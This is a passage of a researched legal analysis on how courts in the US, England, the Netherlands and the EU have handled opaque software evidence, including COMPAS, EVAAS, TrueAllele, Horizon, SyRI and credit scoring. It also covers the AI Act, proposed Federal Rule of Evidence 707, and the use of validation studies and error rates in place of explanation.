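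GPT-5 did best and caught 84.4% of the false citations. It was good at finding cases that did not exist and names that did not match, but caught only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. That share would be higher in ordinary briefs, where far fewer than a quarter of the citations are false. A clerk could still save time by checking only the citations it flagged, but she would miss some errors and spend much of her effort on false alarms.

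Some of the failures came from a lack of access to official texts, not from the model's limitations. Confirming a quotation or a page number requires the official text with its page breaks, which for many American decisions is easy to get only from a commercial database. People without a lawyer face the same obstacle. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend making court decisions and their page numbers freely available, which would help anyone who wants to check a citation, with or without AI.

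## Court rulings on software that the parties could not examine

A defendant can't look up the weights in a company's secret risk score the way anyone with a legal database can look up a case that a chatbot cites. People in that position have asked judges to let them see how the software works or to stop officials from using it, and judges have given very different answers.

### A secret risk score at sentencing

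The leading American case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

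Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, would not reveal how the tool weighs its inputs or turns them into a score. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that he could not challenge the accuracy of his score without this information. His expert witness said that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

Because the scoring method was secret, the two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state believed that it scored everyone the same way and then compared men with men and women with women. A risk factor would raise a man's score, while comparing him only with other men would tend to lower it, since men reoffend more often than women. The court never found out which account was true, but it approved the use of gender on the ground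 that it made the scores more accurate.

No justice dissented from the decision against Loomis. The court reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his COMPAS report, such as the statement that police had arrested him 12 times. He had also seen the same report as the trial judge, so the judge had not relied on anything hidden from him. The judge had said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

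The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings:

- The company keeps its method secret.
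- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies suggest that the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet checked the tool on Wisconsin's population, and it needs constant monitoring.
- Its makers designed it for prison and parole authorities, not for sentencing.

According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

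### Whether the warnings let a judge test the score

The warnings are the same for every defendant, so a judge can learn from them to be careful but can't use them to test a particular score. Suppose a report rates a Black defendant 8 out of 10. The judge reads that the tool may rate minority offenders too high, but she can't tell whether this man's 8 is correct or should have been a 7 or a 4.

Checking the answers in the report doesn't show how each one affected the score. If one of the 12 arrests listed for Loomis had belonged to another man, Loomis could have pointed out the mistake, but nobody in the courtroom could have said how much it had raised his score.

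Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, and the court turned it down without explanation. Abrahamson would have required trial judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. They would probably struggle to do this well for a tool that the state's highest court did not understand.

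The rule about independent reasons is more effective than the warnings, because an appeal court can check whether a judge has followed it. But if the other reasons must be enough on their own, a judge is safest using the score when it doesn't affect the sentence. In Loomis's case, the main evidence that it hadn't was the judge's own statement. Judges can be wrong about what influenced them. In the simulated war crimes appeal, the federal judges never mentioned the sympathy that apparently swayed them.

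Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the Loomis ruling by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An outsider would have trouble distinguishing between the two. Freeman argued soon afterwards in *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) that the court had failed to protect Loomis's right to due process.

### Teachers who could not recalculate their scores

A year later, a federal judge in Texas was much less tolerant of secret scores. The case was the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that compares the progress of a teacher's students on standardized tests with the state average. The result was then divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty:

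teacher's index = EVAAS score ÷ standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five bands. A teacher with a score of −4 and a standard error of 1.99 had an index of −2.01 and fell into that band. With a standard error of 2.01, her index would have been −1.99, putting her one band higher. The teachers' expert said there was no meaningful difference between two such teachers. Yet the district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

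SAS kept its method secret from the teachers and from the district, which did not check the scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them even with far more access to the code than any teacher would get. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but told teachers it could not correct one score without recalculating the rest. It would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. Judge Stephen Smith concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others.

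Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The men could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed, and an appeals court held that this violated due process. Smith thought teachers facing dismissal had the same right to test the evidence against them. The district replied that the scores were only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely ignore the score the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

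Smith let SAS keep its secrets, but in his view a public body must drop a policy of firing people based on secret algorithms if the secrecy denies them due process. This avoids any fight over trade secrets and gives vendors a reason to disclose voluntarily, since public bodies may stop buying products they can't defend in court.

Smith only refused to dismiss the due process claim before trial, and he rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were an irrational way to measure teaching. Education Week (2017) notes the teachers' complaint that the method put those who taught English learners or high achievers at risk of low scores. Smith held that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. That October the district settled, as American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports. It paid $237,000 in legal fees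 and agreed to stop using the system.

The teachers, who stood to lose their jobs, got a stronger right to check their scores than Loomis, who went to prison. This is partly because Houston's scores led directly to dismissals, while Loomis's judge gave other reasons for the sentence. Smith also had to view the evidence in the teachers' favor at that stage of the case. But the Wisconsin court was satisfied with Loomis being able to check the inputs, while Smith wanted people to be able to check the result.

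### Access to the source code of DNA software

A court can also protect a trade secret while letting the other side examine it, as the New Jersey Appellate Division did in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). In 2017, police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. Some of the DNA samples did not meet the criteria for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics. The company's program, TrueAllele, estimates how much more likely the data would be if a particular person had contributed DNA than if an unrelated person had. It linked Pickett to both items.

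The trial judge held a hearing on whether the method was reliable enough to use at trial, and the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code and development records. Perlin replied that the code had about 170,000 lines, and that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. Cybergenetics first offered an inspection under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only and an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. It later relaxed some of these terms, but the two sides could not agree, and the judge denied the lawyers' request.

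The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need may see the source code of new DNA software of this kind, along with records of its design, testing, bugs and changes, under a protective order that keeps them confidential. To assess that need, a judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's property, and anything else relevant.

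Prosecutors had argued that 36 validation studies made it unnecessary to read the code. The court answered that Perlin had written six of the seven studies published in peer-reviewed journals, and that the studies did not directly examine whether the code correctly implemented the method. It pointed to a DNA program used in New York City that had also gone through validation studies. Outsiders who got access to its code found that it dropped some data from its calculation without alerting the user.

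The court's other main example, a rival program called STRmix, is weaker evidence for the value of reading code. The court described errors in STRmix that had affected 60 cases, but acknowledged that testing had revealed them before anyone examined the code. The developer, STRmix (2021), complained less than two weeks after the ruling that several briefs in the case contained incorrect information about its software. The two programs suggest that reading the code and testing the software can each catch mistakes that the other misses.

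### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

New Jersey's judges accepted that software may contain mistakes. English courts, by contrast, presumed for two decades that it worked correctly, which contributed to hundreds of wrongful convictions in the Post Office cases.

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, had to cover any shortfall for which they were responsible. When Horizon showed money missing, many paid it themselves, and the Post Office prosecuted more than 700 people between 1999 and 2015.

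Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this rule served no useful purpose, and Parliament repealed it. The courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

A subpostmaster could rebut the presumption only with evidence of faults in Horizon, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of those faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010, accused of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers asked several times for more information about Horizon, but the trial went ahead without full disclosure. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

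About 550 subpostmasters sued the Post Office together. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that the original version was "not remotely robust". Important evidence came from Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly and to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024.

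Reform of the presumption itself has been slower. The Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on it from January to April 2025, and the presumption was still in force when the call closed. It is hard to write a rule that would have exposed Horizon's faults without requiring an expert witness for every text message. One option would be to require prosecutors to prove that software is reliable only when it calculates or infers something in dispute. They would also have to hand over the software's error records at the start, because a defendant can't request records she doesn't know exist.

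The presumption that a computer was working properly suits machine learning even less than it suited Horizon. Malfunctions caused Horizon's false shortfalls, but a facial recognition system can identify the wrong person while working as designed. Evidence that the system was working properly would therefore do little to show that a match is correct.

### A Dutch fraud detector that the court could not assess

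In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Human rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers had sued the state over the system. Officials could combine up to 17 categories of data, including records of work, debts, housing and benefits, and a risk model then flagged people for investigation.

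The government would not reveal SyRI's risk model or its indicators because it feared that people would adjust their behavior to avoid detection. The claimants thought SyRI used deep learning, and the government denied it. The court said it could not tell who was right without seeing the model.

The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the law did not make the system transparent and verifiable enough for anyone to judge whether the intrusion was justified or whether the system discriminated. Officials had used SyRI only in poorer neighborhoods, and they did not automatically notify the people it flagged. The government did not appeal.

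Neither the Dutch court nor the Wisconsin court knew how the software worked. The Wisconsin judges allowed its use with warnings, while the Dutch judges made the state bear the consequences of its secrecy. The Dutch rule seems better because only the state could have ended the secrecy.

### What "meaningful information" must contain

The most detailed European rulings concern credit scores and the right to "meaningful information" about fully automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation. In the *SCHUFA* case, a German woman asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated a score that had led a bank to refuse her a loan. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision. With this argument, credit agencies could easily avoid giving the information, and the bank couldn't have explained the score because it didn't know how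 SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in 2023. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the ruling, producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Under this test, courts consider the score's practical effect, as Judge Smith did in Houston. The ruling would not have helped a defendant like Loomis in Europe, though, because criminal justice authorities fall under separate data protection rules.

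In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what information a person must be given about an automated assessment. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her a poor credit risk. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score indicating very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

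An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended that CK receive the data about her, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that were given the same value. He also wanted her to see a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule over a year, so that she could check whether the agency's account was true.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show her which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not use either to contest the decision. The complexity of the calculations does not excuse the company from explaining them.

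The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. Suppose the agency had told her that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she had actually lived there for six, she would know at once what to dispute. With only the formula, she might have needed a week and a statistician's help to understand it.

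Trade secrets don't remove this right, but they can limit what the person sees. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much to disclose to the person. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the court held that EU law does not allow this. CK might therefore never see the other people's scores, but a judge could use them to check whether the agency was telling the truth.

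### The AI Act's rules for courts

The European Union's AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems. Those listed in Annex III include AI that a court uses to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, don't count. This category covers only courts and similar bodies that resolve disputes, so it excludes a lawyer's use of the same research tool for a client.

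The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, though the experiments on overreliance suggest that awareness won't prevent it. None of this requires anyone to be able to trace an output through a network.

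Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made using most kinds of system listed in Annex III. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for the role the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken". This requires less explanation than the ruling in CK's case. A judge who used a research tool could probably comply by disclosing that she used it and giving her own reasons, even if she did not know why the tool had recommended one case and not another.

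Most of these duties do not apply yet. The obligations for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new starting date as 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, so the postponement may not cover it. The right to an explanation under the data protection rules already applies.

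### When disclosure explains nothing

In Burrell's terms, nearly all of these cases were about secrecy. Somebody had information that would have helped the other side and kept it back:

| Software | What the other side could not see | What disclosure would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | The weights and the comparison group | Recalculating a score without a mistaken arrest |
| EVAAS | The method, the code and other teachers' data | Recalculating a teacher's score |
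| TrueAllele | The source code and development records | Looking for programming mistakes |
| Horizon | The records of known errors | Showing that a bug could explain a shortfall |
| SyRI | The risk model and its indicators | Finding out what kind of model it was |
| Austrian credit score | How the agency used the customer's data | Finding out why she was refused |

A large neural network would remain opaque after disclosure, so some of the reasoning in these rulings would no longer help the people it protected. Judge Smith considered a teacher's score accurate if the software had calculated it correctly from the right data. A school district could meet that standard by giving a teacher's expert the network and all the data. The expert would run it, get −2.01 again, and still be unable to say what the teacher had done wrong. But reproducing the score would not satisfy an older rule, which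 Smith also cited, that a teacher must learn the cause of her dismissal in enough detail to show any error.

CK's case, decided in 2025, raises the problem most directly, although nothing in the judgment suggests that her score came from a neural network. The agency's explanation to her must describe what it did and be easy to understand. If it had used a large network, a complete list of the parameters would be accurate but useless to her, and a clear summary might be false. Complexity is no excuse for failing to explain, so a company that can't give an accurate and clear explanation would seem unable to use the network lawfully for such decisions.

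The suggestion to show how different data would have changed the result may help, since such a counterfactual test works even on a network that nobody understands. But the test shows only how the network responds to the changes the company chose to try. Courts have yet to settle whether that is enough to explain the "principles actually applied" by a network.

Some objections to software don't depend on disclosure. In the South African school dispute of 2026, Justice Opperman objected that a machine might have made the decision in place of the judge. A complete explanation of the machine would not have answered that objection. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a trial judge in Washington State excluded a phone video that a defense expert had sharpened with AI, though the jury could still watch the original. The judge objected that the software used opaque methods to show what the model "thinks"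 should be in the picture, and that forensic video experts did not generally accept the software.

The reasoning in Pickett's case would apply in part to neural networks. Reading source code reveals little about a network, because the code that runs it can be short and correct while the network's behavior depends largely on its parameters. Records of testing and of changes to the system would still be useful. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the same New Jersey court ordered prosecutors to give the defense information about a facial recognition system, including its error rates. New York police had run a search with the system that made Francisco Arteaga a suspect in a robbery. The information could help a jury decide how much weight to give the match, although it couldn't explain why the system had picked out Arteaga's face.

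England's Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Bridges* (2020), a challenge to live facial recognition by South Wales Police. The manufacturer would not reveal details of the data it had used to train the system, so the police could not tell whether the system made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. The court said that commercial confidentiality might be understandable but did not release the police from their legal duty to consider equality. They had to do everything reasonable to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was not biased, but the court did not require them to understand how it recognized a face.

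## Validation studies as a substitute for explanation

A court that can't get an explanation of a neural network's output may still be able to find out how often the network is wrong. Whether a measured error rate can replace an explanation has become a practical question in the United States, where a panel of judges and lawyers has spent three years drafting a federal rule on machine-generated evidence.

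### What proposed Rule 707 would require

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert witnesses. The party calling an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony:

- will help the judge or jury
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- applies those methods reliably to the case.

The rule clearly applies only when an expert testifies. If a police officer who knows nothing about a facial recognition program reports its match, no federal rule directly requires anyone to prove that the program is reliable. The May agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel drafting the new rule, describes a similar case from 2025, *United States v. Gafford*. A woman put an Apple AirTag in an envelope, mailed it to herself and tracked it to the defendant's home. She couldn't explain how the device worked, but she had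 tested it by mailing something to her brother. The appeals court accepted this under the low standard for authentication, which requires little more than showing that an item is what a party says it is.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Under the version published for comment in August 2025, a judge could admit "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert only if it met the four requirements above. This would apply whenever Rule 702 would cover the same conclusion from a witness. The rule exempts "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and electronic scales.

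The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) sets out the changes to the rule's draft note that the committee tentatively agreed to in November 2025. Under the draft, a judge should usually find that a party offering the output of a system nobody can explain has not shown the method to be reliable. However, that party "may overcome the problem of inexplicability" by showing how the developers trained the system and proving, for example with validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

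The note is wrong to say that systems become inexplicable because a machine has developed "the ability to program itself". An ordinary facial recognition network doesn't program itself, yet nobody can trace a match through its millions of parameters. A lawyer could exploit the mistake by arguing that the passage doesn't apply to such a network.

### A judge's objection and the sniffer dogs

In January 2026 the draft went before the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting of all federal court rules. One judge asked how a jury could hear evidence when nobody could explain how the machine had produced it. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the evidence committee, answered that validation studies can show a very low error rate even if no one can work out how the machine reached its result. He added that human experts who rely on experience can't always say how they reached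 a conclusion either.

The judge wanted an example, and said such evidence could be troubling if someone's liberty was at stake. Capra thought it would rarely be admissible, but suggested a facial recognition match that other evidence supports. He then compared these systems to sniffer dogs. No one knows how a dog reaches its conclusion, but a court can learn that the dog was properly trained and was right in 800 situations, and admit the evidence.

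The comparison with sniffer dogs does show that courts already accept some evidence because of its track record. But a dog's alert usually leads to a search. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that an alert by a dog that had done well in testing or training can justify searching a car. If the case reaches trial, the jury usually hears about the drugs officers found in the car. A face match gives officers no similar place to look for confirmation. The other evidence that Capra mentioned can serve the same purpose, but only if it is independent of the match. An eyewitness who picks the suspect from a lineup adds little if the program chose him because he looks like the robber.

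Dogs also react to their handlers. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011), Lisa Lit and colleagues told 18 handlers that the rooms they were about to search might contain drugs or explosives. The rooms contained neither, but handlers reported at least one alert in 123 of 144 searches. A language model that agrees with the partner's opinion about the oven contract has a similar weakness. Tests with neutral questions would not reveal it, so people validating a model should ask it questions the way its users do.

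Legal scholars also disagree about the judge's question. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue in *Machines Like Me* (2024) that federal law requires judges to assess the method behind a result, and so forbids them to accept a network's results without understanding its method. In *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence* (2025), Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney reply that independent testing can justify trust in a system that no one can explain. They borrow a question from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather board an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has made 100 safe flights but comes with no explanation. Judge Richard Sullivan, then a member of the evidence committee, took a position between the two. According to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence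 Rules*, he said that a machine no witness can explain isn't necessarily unreliable, but that courts can't put it through the traditional analysis.

### What 800 correct results show

A system that makes no errors in 800 tests may still make errors, because rare ones may not have come up. If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of 800 correct results in a row is (1 − p)^800. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

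(1 − p)^800 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/800) ≈ 0.0037

This is about 0.37%, or one error in 270. For more than about 30 tests, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.

| Tests without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (the envelope to the brother) | 95% |
| 100 (the aircraft) | 3% |
| 800 (the dog) | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The aircraft example is thus less persuasive than it seems. After 100 safe flights, an aircraft's record alone can't rule out a crash rate of one in 34 flights, and few people would board a plane with that risk. We trust real aircraft both because they have long records and because engineers understand why they fly.

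The number of tests means little unless the court knows what the tests were. A dog that barked at every bag would score 800 out of 800 if every bag contained drugs. A court therefore needs to know both how often the system reports a false match and how often it misses a real one. The tests should also differ from one another. A court learns less about a face-matching program from 800 photographs of the same forty people than from photographs of 800 people.

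### From an error rate to one suspect

Even an accurately measured error rate doesn't give the chance that a particular match is wrong. Suppose a face-matching program wrongly matches two different people 0.1% of the time, and police compare an image of a robber with a million driver's license photos:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false matches

If the robber is in the database and the program recognizes him, he is one of about 1,001 matches. A prosecutor could truthfully say that the program rejects 99.9% of innocent people, but each match has only about a 0.1% chance of being the robber. Police may look only at the highest-scoring matches, which improves the odds, but the false matches among them will be the people who look most like the robber.

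Now suppose that other evidence has narrowed the search to ten men, one of whom is the robber. The program would produce, on average, only 0.009 false matches among the other nine, so a match is right about 99% of the time. The program and its error rate are the same in both cases. The draft note asks for a "low rate of error" without giving a number, and no single number would work. A judge also needs to know how many people the police searched and what other evidence pointed to the defendant.

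### How laboratories validate DNA software

DNA-matching software has the most developed record of validation in criminal courts. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix analyze samples that contain DNA from several people and produce a likelihood ratio, as one did in Pickett's case. A ratio of 100 means the data are 100 times more likely if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person did.

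To test a program, laboratory staff mix known amounts of DNA from volunteers and use the program to compare each mixture with people who contributed to it and people who didn't. The ratios should be well above 1 for contributors and below 1 for the others.

Testers can also check whether the ratios are the right size. If a program calculates them correctly, the average ratio among people who did not contribute to a mixture is at most 1. So at most one in 100 of these people can get a ratio of 100 or higher, because otherwise they alone would push the average above 1. A tester who compares mixtures with 10,000 non-contributors should find at most about 100 such ratios. However, prosecutors often present ratios in the millions or billions, and checking those this way would take millions or billions of comparisons.

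In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed the studies. It noted that the programs' developers had done most of them, and it called for independent studies. It considered the method proven only for mixtures of up to three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA.

STRmix's developers responded with a much larger study, which collected results from 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures of three to six people (Jo-Anne Bright and colleagues, *Internal validation of STRmix*, 2018). The program distinguished contributors from non-contributors less well when a person had left little DNA or when more people had contributed. The laboratories ran the tests, but the developers helped write the study, so it only partly met the call for independence. In a 2021 draft review, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concluded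 that outsiders still lacked enough public data to assess how reliably laboratories interpret DNA mixtures.

The dispute over small shares of DNA reached court in *United States v. Gissantaner*. The police had found a gun carrying DNA from three people, and STRmix calculated that the data were 49 million times more likely if Daniel Gissantaner was one of them. His estimated share was 7%, far below the council's 20%. A trial judge excluded the result. In 2021 an appeals court reversed that decision, finding that the software had been tested, peer reviewed and used widely enough in laboratories for a jury to hear the result.

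Validated programs can also disagree. William Thompson's *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023) examines a federal case in which STRmix and TrueAllele analyzed the same DNA evidence. Both programs favored the conclusion that the suspect had not contributed, but STRmix favored it by a factor of 24 and TrueAllele by a factor of at least 1.2 million. Thompson compared the calculations at each DNA location and traced the gap to differences in the programs' assumptions and settings. Validation had not shown which number to trust, and Thompson could investigate only because the programs use equations that an expert can follow. If two neural networks disagreed this much, an expert would have much more trouble finding out why.

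These programs are also well suited to validation, because a laboratory can make as many samples with known answers as it can afford. Even so, the court in Pickett's case did not accept validation studies as a substitute for access to the source code.

### When an error rate does not carry over

NIST tests face-matching programs on photographs it chooses, and its results show how much an error rate can depend on who is in the pictures. In 2019 it reported results for 189 programs from 99 developers. When the programs compared two photographs, many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. An average can hide such differences. An overall false match rate of 0.1% could mean 0.02% for nine-tenths of the population and 0.82% for the other tenth.

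The makeup of the database matters as well. In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued the St. Louis police over an arrest based largely on a false face match. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the match came from a database consisting mostly of people of color who had received traffic tickets. The officers had no training in using the software. The court could have learned little about that search from a low average error rate.

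Sometimes a system passes its tests for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. Jurs and DeVito describe a program that seemed to recognize horses but was detecting a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures. Another told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Tests on held-back pictures from the same collections would have confirmed that both programs were accurate, but an explanation, even a rough one, exposed the problem. This is the best reason to keep asking for explanations even when the error rate looks good.

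Whenever a vendor updates a model, someone has to run the tests again. This takes little work if an answer key already exists, but the vendor must not have trained the new version on it. Robert Thies, a lawyer who commented on the rule, suggests that a party should have to identify the version that produced its evidence, along with any settings that affect performance. Anyone testing a language model should also ask it each question several times because, as the New York City Bar Association points out, the answers can vary.

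Validation is hardest to apply to open-ended legal reasoning, because questions such as whether the bakery's oven arrived "materially late" have no settled answer. Suppose two judges independently decide 100 such disputes and agree on 80. A model that always agrees with the first judge has an error rate of zero measured against her decisions and 20% measured against the other judge's. A panel could vote on each case, but the error rate would then measure disagreement with the majority. Audits of legal research tools mostly avoid this problem by using questions with settled answers, so a model's score on them is weak evidence of how well it handles the questions that people go to court over.

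### Who wants the rule and who does not

The evidence committee's reporter counted 59 comments on Rule 707. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reported that lawyers at the first hearing were skeptical.

The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the proposal. It argued that the problem was still largely hypothetical and that existing rules could deal with it. It also feared that vague terms would cause disputes over evidence that courts now admit without difficulty. Finally, it objected that a hearing under Rule 707 would usually assess a tool rather than one expert's opinion, so a single ruling could affect many later cases and lawyers might choose strategically where to seek it. That risk is real, but a good validation study is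 worth paying for precisely because many courts can use it when they assess the same tool.

Capra replied that the existing rules do not test reliability. The standard for authentication is low, and judges generally have to assume that evidence is true when they weigh it against the risk of unfair prejudice.

Accounts also differ on how often parties offer such evidence without an expert. Testimony in U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) called it improbable that anyone would try. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said it was already happening in criminal cases, often through officers who could not explain the system they had used. Both accounts may be right, since civil litigants usually hire experts, while police officers testify about the tools they use every day.

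Defense lawyers and civil liberties groups mostly want stricter requirements. Owens supported the rule. The American Civil Liberties Union also supported it but wanted the party offering the evidence to call an expert, because nobody can cross-examine a document and companies that sell a tool have a strong incentive to overstate its accuracy. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, asked for experts, independent testing and data that represent the population in the case. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers feared that the rule would encourage prosecutors to offer evidence without calling experts, and wanted disclosure requirements for them.

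Trial lawyers were divided over the rule. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported it as a necessary safeguard. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objected that the term "machine-generated" could cover almost any device. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group aligned with corporate defendants, thought the text was too permissive and wanted a presumption that only an expert can present machine-generated opinions. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which promotes free enterprise, warned that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

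Some of this opposition comes from misreading the rule. Several lawyers thought it would cover emails, though it applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. Others thought it would make AI evidence easier to admit, but Capra compared it to "a road sign that says 'Go Back'", meant to persuade parties to call an expert.

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a specialist in law and computing, were among the strongest supporters. They said it is not unusual for parties to call the wrong person to vouch for technical evidence, and that judges could manage disputes by requiring early disclosure.

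An expert witness can't explain a large network's output, but can defend the validation study. The other side's lawyer can ask who chose the test cases, whether any resembled the case at hand, and how the study dealt with failures. Requiring an expert witness therefore complements accepting validation, and a validation report without a witness is a poor substitute for having both.

### A rule on hold

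The evidence committee met on May 7, 2026, and decided not to advance the rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a new draft that the members preferred. The draft replaces "machine-generated evidence" with evidence produced by "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires reasonable notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in "exceptional circumstances" a judge could rely on other proof.

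Under the new note, this other proof could include convincing validation tests and objective studies. Judges should also consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the other side can get access to it. These points would address much of the trouble in the DNA studies if courts applied them strictly. The earlier draft suggested that judges warn jurors not to assume that machine evidence is reliable or unreliable just because a machine produced it, and the new note drops "or unreliable" from that warning.

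The committee wanted technology experts to examine this draft before it went further. In *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, Overley (2026) called the decision a dramatic delay. The mini-conference was set for October 15, 2026, and the committee was due to meet in Boston that month, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. Beforehand, in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, LCJ asked the committee to discuss whether lawyers can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine.

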